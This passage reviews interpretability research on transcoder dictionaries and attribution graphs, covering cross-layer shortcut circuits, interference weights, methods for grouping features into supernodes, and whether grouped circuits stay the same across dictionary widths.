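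A wider dictionary may not help much with text that is very unlike its training data. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the text. They attribute missing features partly to dictionaries that are too small, but more features trained on the same data may not reconstruct such unusual text much better.

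### Paths through several layers

The choice between PLTs and CLTs changes path length more directly than width does. In the first section's comparison at equal width, paths averaged 3.7 steps for the PLTs and 2.3 for the CLT. The CLT collapsed the seven-step Copenhagen chain.

Such chains form because models often strengthen the same signal in layer after layer. The norm of the residual stream tends to grow through the network, and a signal that doesn't grow with it becomes harder for later layers to read. A PLT needs a separate feature for each layer that strengthens the signal, while one CLT feature can write to all of those layers.

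A chain of PLT features is therefore a kind of splitting along depth. Copies in successive layers excite one another and lengthen the path, whereas children in the same layer have no edges between them and increase the number of edges to other nodes. If the dictionary lacks the Copenhagen feature for one layer, the analyst may not be able to trace the path back any further. The CLT reduces this risk, but it also hides any real interaction between layers, such as the one that may exist between Copenhagen and Denmark features.

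### Whether CLTs skip real steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) argues that this is a systematic problem. Its main evidence is a toy network with a known two-step circuit. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if the two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer feature, whereas a PLT kept the second step. The CLT's first-layer features formed a lookup table, in which four features each fired on one of the four input combinations that make the answer true and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output.

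The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors. Writing equally long vectors to $n$ layers multiplies that length by only $\sqrt{n}$, while using $n$ separate features multiplies the penalty by $n$. Once the tanh levels off, writing to more layers adds almost nothing to the penalty.

Width limits how many shortcuts a CLT can learn. If the toy network combined $n$ XORs instead of two, the two-step circuit would need $2n+1$ units and the lookup table would need $2^n$ features, one for each combination with a true answer. For $n=10$, that is 21 units versus 1,024 features. But when the answer is true, the lookup table has one active feature and the two-step circuit has $n+1$, so the sparsity penalty favors the table once the CLT is wide enough to hold it. By this reasoning, a wider CLT could reveal some steps and hide others.

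The evidence from language models is weaker. CLTs for GPT-2 had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while PLTs trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B fits this pattern less well, since its layer 16 was more active than the average layer. In a case study, Gemma 2 2B predicted "sell" in the MIT software licence. The CLT graph looked like a memorised lookup, while the PLT graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Those features also fired on other texts with such lists, and steering against them changed the prediction to "selling". This suggests the CLT missed something real, but the model could also have memorised the licence, in which case the CLT graph would be more accurate.

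CLTs' higher replacement scores at matched parameter counts don't refute the criticism, because a lookup table that skips a step can still get a perfect score. Perturbation tests are more relevant. In the tests by Ameisen et al., the two designs matched the direction of the language model's response about equally well.

A shortcut that gives the right output on familiar inputs can still fail on unfamiliar ones, as the toy network shows. For $a=2$ and $b=c=d=-1$, the first layer computes $a-b-1=2$ and the second layer outputs $2-1=1$. A lookup feature for positive $a$ and $c$ and negative $b$ and $d$ fires only if $a-b+c-d$ exceeds 3. Here it equals 3, and no other lookup feature fires either, so the table outputs 0.

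### Large weights between features that never fire together

The virtual weights of Dunefsky and colleagues are the same on every prompt, so reading a model's circuits directly from them would avoid having to choose prompts. This is difficult mainly because many pairs of features with large weights never fire together, so those weights have no effect.

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the width. A CLT with $N$ features spread evenly over 17 layers has about $0.47N^2$ pairs of features in different layers, which is 42 billion pairs for 300,000 features and 47 trillion for 10 million. If 88 features are active on every token, each token has at most 3,828 active pairs. A sample of 150 million tokens then covers at most 574 billion pairs, or about 1% of those in the larger dictionary.

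Some unused weights are large by chance. If the weights between unrelated features follow a normal distribution, about one in 3.5 million lies more than five standard deviations above zero. That would be about 12,000 weights in the smaller dictionary and 13 million in the larger one.

Splitting adds unused weights that aren't accidental. Suppose $P$ excites $T$, and both split by the same three contexts. With $p+q_i$ as the children's decoders and $e+r_j$ as the children's encoders, the weight from child $i$ to child $j$ is

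$$(p+q_i)\cdot(e+r_j) = p\cdot e + p\cdot r_j + q_i\cdot e + q_i\cdot r_j.$$

All nine weights include the parents' connection $p\cdot e$. If only one context occurs at a time, only the three matching pairs fire together, and the other six weights can be large but are never used.

Ameisen and colleagues found large unused weights when they sampled 1,000 features from the 18-layer model's CLT and recorded which pairs fired together over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that never fired together in those tokens.

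Training does little to prevent this. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) finds that, in autoencoders whose encoder and decoder share directions, training pushes features towards perpendicular directions only if they fire together. This is only indirect evidence for transcoders, which don't share directions in this way. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network on two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were strongly negative.

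Interference weights can also arise without a dictionary. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines a one-layer transformer that completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, and this weight makes predictions slightly worse. It connects an input token to an output token without passing through a transcoder, so changing the transcoder's width could not remove it. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

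Attribution graphs avoid most of the problem because they contain only features that fire on the prompt. For weights across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how often and how strongly the two fire together:

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

For a "say a game name" feature, accounting for which features fire together removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list. It also removes real inhibitory connections, because a feature that always silences another never fires with it. In a wide dictionary, where many child features are rare, a pair may be missing only because the text sample is too small.

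## Grouping features into supernodes

Analysts make a pruned graph readable by merging nodes that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes. A feature that fires on two words has two nodes, which can belong to different supernodes. If the features that a broad feature splits into are all in one supernode, merging could undo much of the effect of splitting.

### Grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues treat the three "Digital" features in the acronym graph as one unit because the differences between them don't matter for the prompt. The only relevant fact about the word is that it starts with D.

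They group features that fire in similar contexts, have similar links to input or output tokens, or have similar edges. They choose the criterion based on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They also prefer groups whose members promote each other and push downstream nodes in the same direction.

In the previous section's example, a parent feature with an edge of +6 splits into children with edges of +8 and −2. An analyst who follows the same-direction rule would put these children in separate supernodes. The wide graph would then show one supernode that excites the output and another that inhibits it, while the narrow graph has a single excitatory feature.

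Grouping can change which part of a graph looks most important. In the interactive version of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph, one of the "say DA_" features has edges of 0.098, 0.045 and 0.017 from the three "Digital" features, and edges of 0.083, 0.065, 0.056 and 0.047 from four "Analytics" features. The strongest single input is a "Digital" feature, but the "Analytics" group contributes more in total, 0.25 compared with 0.16.

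Deciding which features belong in a group takes judgement. A fourth feature, for "digital" in compound nouns, isn't in the "Digital" group, although its edge of 0.016 to the same "say DA_" feature is almost as strong as the weakest member's. Groups can also contain features that have little in common outside the prompt. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode combines features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan".

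Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by decoder vectors and by the graph's matrix of edges, but found that no automated method covered the range of groupings they needed. Groups like this one help explain why, since a "synergy" feature would probably not cluster with a celebrity feature by decoder direction.

The manual work is slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the time at one to two researcher-hours per graph, and *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) puts it at about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst. At that rate, comparing several hundred prompts at two widths would take one person most of a year.

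### Edges between supernodes

Once the groups exist, their edges have to be combined. Let $S$ and $T$ be the sets of nodes in the source and target supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge between the groups as

$$E_{S\to T} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{s\in S} f_t\,A'_{ts}, \qquad F=\sum_{t\in T} f_t.$$

Here $f_t$ is the weight frac_external. Judging by the name, it is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from outside its supernode. $A'$ is probably the normalised edge matrix, in which each node's inputs sum to one.

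On this reading, suppose a target group has two nodes. The first gets 60% of its input from the source group and the rest from elsewhere outside its own group, so its weight is 1. The second gets 50% of its input from the first node, 10% from the source group and 40% from elsewhere, so its weight is 0.5. The edge is then

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1}{1.5} = 0.43.$$

A plain average would give 0.35. The formula gives the second node less weight because part of its input comes from the first node, which is already in the group. If all of the second node's input came from the first, its weight would be zero and the edge would be 0.6. The formula can therefore merge a chain of similar features, such as the seven Copenhagen features in the PLT graph, without diluting the edges into the chain.

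The formula adds over sources and averages over targets, which suits the way splitting changes edges. A source's children divide the parent's edge, while each child of a target receives the parent's full edge. In the earlier example, where one edge of 6 became twelve edges that sum to 24, the formula gives 6 again.

Grouping doesn't remove the distortion from children with opposite signs, because normalisation comes before the sum. If an analyst grouped the +8 and −2 children, their combined edge to the output would be 0.43 if $A'$ keeps the signs and 0.71 if it uses absolute values, compared with 0.60 for the unsplit parent.

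### Why graphs contain many similar features

Ameisen and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, which differ in what they imply about grouping.

One source of similar features is the amplification of the same signal across many layers, described in the previous section. Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that models need this amplification because layers write new information at a larger scale instead of erasing the old. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest that several MLP layers may carry out a single step together, which they call cross-layer superposition. In both cases the similar features belong to one mechanism, and grouping them represents that mechanism as a single supernode.

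A CLT should remove most of this repetition. Some seems to remain, because the "say D_" features in the acronym graph include features in layers 11, 12 and 13. But amplification can't explain the "Digital" group, whose members are all in layer 1.

Another explanation is that transcoders have no mechanism for keeping features at several levels of abstraction at once, so a broad concept can end up as a set of narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues think a hierarchical design may be necessary. This explanation is the one most closely tied to width, and it fits the "Digital" group well.

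Similar features may also do different jobs. Two-digit addition is a good test because a plot over all pairs of numbers shows exactly when a feature fires. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, these plots showed that some features respond to sums at different levels of precision and others track only the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that in ordinary text they often put specialised features into broad groups such as "harmful request" because they can't see the differences. Grouping would then hide part of the mechanism.

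These explanations can all be true of the same graph. A supernode might contain two children of one concept, a later copy of one of them, and a feature with a slightly different function. The grouping alone does not show which is which.

### Grouping descriptions with a language model

Patel, Zhang and Hu automated grouping by giving text descriptions of the features to a language model, GPT-5 mini. They used Gemma 2 2B with the original Gemma Scope PLTs. Their pipeline has four steps:

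1. **Describe.** For each feature in the pruned graph, GPT-5 mini receives five texts on which the feature fires strongly, and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. It writes a short description, such as "Texas (state)" or "say capital city".
2. **Group.** It receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, the prompt, and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. It proposes named supernodes and leaves irrelevant features ungrouped.
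3. **Assign.** It receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and either adds them to existing groups or leaves them out. It has instructions to create a new group only rarely.
4. **Refine.** It drops irrelevant groups, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

Under the instructions, a feature that represents Texas and one that promotes the word "Texas" go in separate groups, and most purely grammatical features stay ungrouped. The right level of detail depends on the prompt. For a question about Dallas, for example, Texas might have its own group while the neighbouring states share one. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents for 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for about 585 features.

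#### Comparison with human groups

Patel and colleagues compared the results with human annotations of 15 graphs from the *circuit-tracer* library. They used two tests, both based on a short description of each supernode. In the feature test, a language model has to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to the supernode. In the text test, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate a feature in the supernode.

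| Grouping | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | | |

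The pipeline's groups match the human ones on the text test and clearly beat them on the feature test. The lead on the feature test is less impressive than it looks because the nine wrong options come from features that the annotation left ungrouped. A person who groups 34 features out of several hundred probably leaves out many related ones, which are hard to rule out as wrong options. When the pipeline processes every feature, it mostly leaves out those it judged irrelevant, which may explain the jump to 93.4%. The top-50 and top-100 rows give a fairer comparison because their groups are about the same size as the human ones.

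The tests also favor groups whose members have similar descriptions, since GPT-5 mini used those descriptions to form the groups. A person who grouped features by their edges would get no credit for it. The ranking on the feature test stayed the same when Patel and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

The pipeline grouped nearly eight times as many features in the full graph as in the top 50, but the number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. This gives some reason to expect that a wider dictionary will add members to supernodes rather than add supernodes. But part of the stability comes from the procedure, because the instructions discourage new groups after the first 50 features. Without the refining step, the number of groups rose from 8.7 to 11.1.

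#### Two-hop questions

Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with a known intermediate step, such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is", where the model has to get from Birmingham to Alabama to Montgomery. The intermediate step is a US state in half of the prompts and another country in the rest. In 97 of the 100 graphs, the pipeline produced a supernode for the correct state or country. Two of the other graphs contained suitable features that the pipeline failed to group, and one contained none after pruning.

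GPT-5 mini receives the prompt, so it could in principle have based these groups on the prompt and general knowledge of where Birmingham is, instead of on the feature descriptions. The instructions are meant to prevent this by requiring group names to come from the members' descriptions. Steering experiments also support the labels, since suppressing the intermediate supernode made the correct answer less likely. These graphs are small, averaging about 45 features each, and the intermediate step is a named place, which is easy to recognise in a description.

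#### Arithmetic

The pipeline did badly on about 200 addition prompts. According to earlier work, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Of the 1,885 supernodes in the addition graphs, only 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Another 1,228 were named after surface tokens, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and 542 were generic groups for producing a number.

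Gemma 2 2B may add differently from Haiku, so some of the missing structure might not exist. But the descriptions are probably a large part of the problem. Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble interpreting addition features from example texts. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in the examples, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They corrected the mistake only by using plots over all pairs of numbers.

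The arithmetic groups still scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test, measured on 20 of the graphs. A high score therefore shows that a group's members resemble each other, but not that the groups explain how the model reaches its answer.

#### Searching many graphs

When grouping takes little human effort, researchers can also use attribution graphs to search many prompts for interesting behavior. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, which would take a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. They reviewed the ten highest-rated graphs by hand and found two worth reporting. On the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", the model predicted "Fork". The graph contained several groups about rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When they let the model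 continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so the river features may reflect planning ahead.

### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. A feature that fires on "is" in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" could detect the word "is" or promote whatever comes next. Distinguishing between the two requires comparing the feature's responses across varied prompts.

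They use Gemma 2 2B and the public CLT with 2.5 million features. After selecting the influential features in a graph, they have a language model list the main concepts in the prompt and write four or five probe prompts about those concepts, worded much like the original. They then measure how strongly each feature fires on every token of every probe. Finally, they apply fixed rules to these measurements, in the order below, to give each feature a role and a name.

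| Role | Main rule | Name of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | peaks on one and the same token on at least 80% of the probes | that token |
| Say X | peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later | the nearby content word |
| Relationship | fires diffusely over the whole probe | its strongest content word, plus "related" |
| Concept | most other features, usually with peaks on several content words | its strongest content word |

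Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For example, one feature in layer 20 fires weakly on "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the probes it fires on "is", "the" and "as", most strongly just before "capital", so the rules name it "Say (capital)". Anyone who disagrees with an assignment can trace it to a particular threshold, which is harder when a language model makes the assignment. A post on the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports that the labels often agree with automatic descriptions when a feature has one clear meaning, and add structure when those descriptions are generic.

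On the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including "Texas", "Austin" and "Say (Austin)". The public human annotation of the same prompt has 21 features in five supernodes. The automatic groups had a replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.30 and 0.70 for the human groups. Higher scores were expected because the automatic groups contain more than 20 times as many features.

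In their main test, an entity swap, Birardi and Paulo suppress the features of one state, amplify the corresponding features of another, and check whether the model now names the second state's capital. With Texas as the target, this worked for 40 of 49 source states when they amplified features from the automatic groups and for 38 when they used the human groups. Random sets of features never worked. Because the automatic and human groups performed almost equally well, the hundreds of extra features in the automatic groups added little control.

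Over all pairs of states, the swap succeeded in 72.8% of cases. The rates were 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. Controls using the same number of random features from the same layers reached at most 7.6%, and controls using the most influential features reached at most 7.1%. The grouping therefore provides information that influence alone does not. The supernode rates are based on the best of several combinations of supernodes and strengths tried for each pair, though the controls had a similar search.

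The rules have weaknesses that affect comparisons between dictionaries. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on pilot graphs and didn't measure how sensitive the results are to them. The list of function words is English, and the method did not transfer cleanly to French. Two features for one concept end up in separate supernodes if their strongest tokens differ, because the names have to match. All four test domains are two-step factual questions, so it isn't known how well the method would work on arithmetic or code.

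### Grouping by attributions or by activation distributions

Other methods cluster features by numerical similarity and don't need names for the groups. According to Patel and colleagues, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds an attribution profile for each MLP neuron and clusters the profiles. The same method could in principle be used on transcoder features. It is closer to the edge-based clustering that Ameisen and colleagues found insufficient than to grouping by descriptions.

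Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare features by the contexts in which they fire. They object to comparing decoder vectors from different layers because the vectors were trained to reconstruct different activations. This may be another reason clustering by decoder vectors failed in circuit tracing, where a group of features can span many layers.

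For each feature, they take the $K$ tokens on which it fires most strongly and give each token a weight proportional to the activation. The weights $w$ add up to one, so multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant changes nothing. Each token $p$ also has a vector $z_p$, which joins the language model's hidden states from all layers at that token. The distance between features $i$ and $j$ is the smallest cost of moving one set of weights onto the other, known as the Wasserstein distance:

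$$D(i,j)=\min_{\pi \ge 0}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,c(z_p,z_q), \qquad \sum_q \pi_{pq}=w_{i,p}, \quad \sum_p \pi_{pq}=w_{j,q}.$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from token $p$ to token $q$, and $c$ is the cost of moving one unit of weight between them.

Suppose feature $i$ has weights of 0.75 on token $x$ and 0.25 on token $y$, and feature $j$ has 0.5 on $x$ and 0.5 on $z$. Let $y$ and $z$ be similar contexts at a distance of 0.2 from each other, with $x$ at a distance of 1 from both. The optimal plan leaves 0.5 on $x$, moves 0.25 from $x$ to $z$ and moves 0.25 from $y$ to $z$. The distance between the features is 0 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Two features can be close even if they share few tokens, as long as they fire in similar contexts.

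Supernodes then come from choosing a partition $\mathcal{C}$ of the nodes that minimises the average distances within groups:

$$\min_{\mathcal{C}} \sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{1}{|C|(|C|-1)} \sum_{u \ne v \in C} D(u,v).$$

The objective doesn't determine how many groups there should be. If single-feature groups contribute zero, the total is lowest when every feature has its own group, so the analyst or the clustering algorithm has to set the number. This is a serious problem for comparing widths, because the chosen number could hide or create a difference between them.

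Cao and colleagues prove that their distance changes little when the activation distributions change little. They also prove that the nearest match for a feature is correct if it is closer than the second-nearest by more than twice the estimation error. Near-identical features, which splitting produces in large numbers, are least likely to meet this condition. In their experiments, matching features across layers by this distance was more accurate than matching them by decoder vectors or with a language model. On the Dallas prompt, grouping features by this distance gave supernodes similar to the public manual ones. They worked with sparse autoencoders, so the distance is untested on transcoder graphs.

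### What counts as similar

| Method | Two nodes belong together if | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | they share the property that matters for the claim | example texts, promoted tokens and edges |
| Language model | their descriptions name the same concept and role | five example texts and promoted tokens |
| Probe prompts | they have the same role and the same name | activations on four or five related prompts |
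| Attribution profiles | their attributions are similar | attributions |
| Activation distributions | they fire in similar contexts | hidden states where each feature fires most strongly |

The methods can disagree about the same features. Two "say during" features, one for wars and one for seasons, have the same effect on the output but fire on different texts. An analyst would group them because of the shared effect, and the probe method would too if both fired on the probes and "during" followed. Cao and colleagues' distance could group or separate them, because the contexts differ but the late hidden states probably both point towards "during".

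Every method leaves out part of the graph. In the full-graph condition, Patel and colleagues' pipeline grouped about a third of the features, and Birardi and Paulo's rules grouped 39% of the features on the Dallas prompt. Some of the ungrouped features are grammatical or noisy, but others may matter. The descriptions pipeline ignores each feature's layer, token position and edges, so it can merge features that have the same meaning but act on different parts of the computation.

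The most important information lost by grouping features may be how members of a group differ. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two CLT features that both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. On the question "What is the color of grass?", inhibiting one changed the model's answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature connects to downstream features for hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Someone grouping features by their descriptions would probably put both in the same supernode on the grass prompt, although only one affects the answer.

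To test how well descriptions predict such effects, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group that changes the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have the effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 with example texts alone, 0.446 with example texts and promoted tokens, 0.381 with example texts and the strongest downstream features, and 0.355 with all three kinds of information. Anthropic picked these groups to be hard, and ten is a small number. But the first two scores are close to chance, and they come from the same kinds of information that Patel and colleagues give their pipeline. Adding each feature's strongest downstream connections to its description would be an easy improvement to try.

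## Whether grouping gives the same circuit at every width

If all the children of a split feature go into one supernode, the supernode might play the same role as the parent did in the narrow graph. The simplified circuit would then be the same at every width, and the choice of width would matter much less. No published study seems to have tested this by tracing the same prompts with transcoders of several widths, grouping the features and scoring how well the circuits agree. But the conditions under which grouping must work can be worked out from the arithmetic of attribution graphs, and a few related experiments suggest how it can fail.

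### What has to agree

A circuit is width-invariant if the grouped graphs of a prompt at any two widths meet three conditions:

1. Every important group in one graph has exactly one counterpart in the other.
2. The edges between groups agree within a tolerance. If $S'$ and $T'$ are the counterparts of $S$ and $T$, then $|E_{S\to T}-E_{S'\to T'}|\le\varepsilon$.
3. Suppressing or amplifying a group has the same predicted effect on the output as doing so to its counterpart, within a tolerance $\delta$.

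Researchers have to choose the tolerances and decide what counts as important before they see the graphs. They might count a group as important if it supplies at least 5% of the input to the output node.

Pairing groups by name is easy but unreliable, because "Texas" could stand for features that detect the word or features that promote it. Comparing the vectors the groups write is safer. With a PLT, the members of a group in one layer write $v_S=\sum_{k\in S}a_k d_k$, and two groups are likely counterparts if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. If the children's contributions add up to their parent's, the vectors are identical however many children there are.

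Very coarse groups agree across widths automatically. If an analyst puts all PLT features at one layer and token position into a single group, along with the error node and any decoder bias, that group writes the true MLP output. Its total edge to each output token is then the same at every width, but the graph explains almost nothing. A fair test therefore has to count the groups as well as measure how well they agree.

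An attribution graph can also mispredict the effect of an intervention, because it contains only the features that were active beforehand and the intervention can push other features over their thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* measured this in small language models with TopK autoencoders. In 74% to 89% of cases, switching off one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for most of the change in activations.

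Predicting these entries and exits cut the median error for the next layer's activations from 0.74 to 0.12 on one pair of autoencoders. On a subject–verb agreement task, however, the corrected activations predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the ordinary graph did, with an average error of 0.285 logits compared with 0.146. Although this result comes from one task and one pair of autoencoders, it is a reason to compare effects on the output rather than on other features.

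The intervention should also cover related prompts. Lindsey and colleagues describe a study by the company Goodfire, which traced GPT-2 on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One CLT feature was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers. A narrower dictionary might instead have a general feature for "a larger number than this". The two dictionaries' graphs could match on this prompt, but suppressing the general feature would also affect prompts with the year 1750, where the specialised feature is inactive.

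### When grouping must succeed

In the toy graph used earlier to explain node counts, the output gets 0.60 of its input from feature P, 0.25 from feature Q and 0.15 from an error node. Suppose P splits into three children with shares of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.12. If the analyst groups the children before pruning, the group's share is 0.28 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.60, the same as P's. If the analyst prunes first, the weakest child is removed and the group's share is 0.48.

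| Graph | Share of P or its children | Kept at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.60 | P |
| Wide, grouped and then pruned | 0.60 | the children's group |
| Wide, pruned and then grouped | 0.48 | two of the children, and Q |

Grouping before pruning gives the same graph at both widths. If pruning comes first, the wide graph loses a fifth of the parent's contribution and includes Q, which the narrow graph leaves out. Grouping afterwards can't remove either difference.

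Pruning the weakest child can also make the wide dictionary look worse than it is. When Lindsey and colleagues score a pruned graph, they add each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position, so the weakest child's 0.12 would count as unexplained even though the dictionary had explained it.

If the children's edges have opposite signs, as in the earlier example of +8 and −2, the analyst also has to add them up before normalising. The best order is therefore:

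1. Group all the active features.
2. Add up the signed edges from each group to each target.
3. Normalise the sums and compute influence.
4. Prune whole groups.

An edge into a group should be a suitably weighted average of the edges into its children. Suppose a node X supplies half of the first child's input and a fifth of the input to each of the other two. The paths from X through the children then carry 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.204 of the output's input. If all the children's input comes from outside the group, the formula of Ameisen and colleagues weights the three children equally. The edge from X to the group is then 0.30, and the path through the group carries only 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. Weighting each child by its share of the group's effect on the output gives an edge of 0.34 and the correct total of 0.204.

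Current practice is to prune before grouping. The pipeline of Patel and colleagues groups the features of a pruned graph, and Hanna and Ameisen cap the number of feature nodes before pruning. Cost is one reason. At the pipeline's price of about 60 cents for 585 features, grouping the 880 features that the 18-layer model's widest CLT gives on a ten-token prompt would cost about 90 cents, and grouping the 26,000 features of the earlier PLT example about $27.

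A compromise that takes less work is to prune lightly, group the remaining nodes, and then check whether any removed nodes belong to those groups. The check is needed because even light pruning can drop children. In the toy graph, a threshold of 0.95 would remove the weakest child.

### How grouping can fail

A narrow feature may combine two concepts that a wider dictionary separates. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph of Patel and colleagues includes a feature for "capital" in the financial sense and another that promotes the names of capital cities. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a single feature for the word "capital", with an edge of +3 to "say Austin", while a wider one has a political "capital" feature with an edge of +4 and a financial one with −1. The graphs differ because the narrow dictionary merges the two senses. An analyst could group the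 two wide features to match the narrow graph, but this would make the wide graph less accurate by hiding that the financial sense works against the answer.

The narrow dictionary may also lack a feature. In the earlier example without a "Texas" feature, part of the path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" ran through an error node. Grouping can't fix this because it only combines existing nodes. An analyst could match the error node to the wide graph's "Texas" group, and their edges might agree, but the label would come entirely from the wide dictionary.

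Missing features are a serious problem in practice. Lindsey and colleagues report that there are sometimes so many error nodes that researchers can't trace the important circuits. Shi and colleagues note that removing the residual stream error nodes from circuits built from sparse autoencoders severely disrupts the model.

Absorption causes a different kind of gap, in the wide graph rather than the narrow one. If the prompt asks for the first letter of "short", it may be that the narrow graph has a "starts with S" feature, while in the wide graph the "short" feature also represents the first letter. The wide graph then has a group for the word but none for the letter.

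Moving the "short" feature into a letter group would leave the word group empty. The node belongs in both groups, but most grouping methods, including Cao and colleagues' method, put each node in at most one. An analyst who knew the direction for the letter S could split the node's edges into a letter part and a word part. Chanin and colleagues had such a direction from their probe, but for most concepts there isn't one.

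Two groups can have matching edges to other groups and still respond differently to an intervention if a member of one also has unrelated effects. Suppose the narrow "Texas" feature and the wide "Texas" group have the same edge to "say Austin", but one member of the wide group also fires on place names in general and promotes the word "the". Suppressing either one changes the probability of "Austin" through "say Austin", but suppressing the wide group also changes it by making "the" less likely. A comparison of the edges between groups would miss this second effect, because the edge responsible leads to a node that isn't in any group.

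All of these failures lower the agreement between widths, but an analyst's expectations can raise it. Anyone who knows that Dallas is in Texas will look for a "Texas" group in both graphs. The pipeline of Patel and colleagues has the same weakness to some degree, because GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and the likely next tokens when it forms the groups. It also receives the prompt when it describes each feature, with instructions to use the prompt only for disambiguation. Two graphs with little in common could therefore get similar groups.

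The addition prompts suggest that this effect has limits, because GPT-5 mini can add but almost never named a group after an arithmetic mechanism. Expectations are probably more of a risk when the expected intermediate step is a single familiar word, like the name of a state.

### Neurons and transcoder features on the same prompts

In the nearest published experiment, Patel and colleagues kept the model (Gemma 2 2B), the prompts (100 two-hop questions) and the grouping method fixed, but used MLP neurons as graph nodes instead of transcoder features. To make the comparison fair, they collected example texts for the neurons from the same kind of data and described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

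| Nodes | Nodes per graph | Grouped | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |
| MLP neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |

The neuron graphs could have up to 150 nodes, so that the number of grouped nodes would be similar. This lowers the share that gets grouped, because less influential nodes are harder to group. In an earlier test on 15 other prompts, the pipeline grouped 54% of the top 50 transcoder features and 45% of the top 150. The extra nodes therefore probably explain some, but not most, of the gap between 60% and 22%.

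The groups differed too. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" group and the neuron graph did not. For the same question about Wilmington, which is in Delaware, the transcoder graph had groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey that the neuron graph lacked. These individual examples don't show how often the intermediate step is missing.

A likely explanation is that several neurons together represent Vermont, and none of their descriptions mentions it. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 responded, each with several unrelated meanings. The transcoder's features each combined two to four neurons, and some were specific to red.

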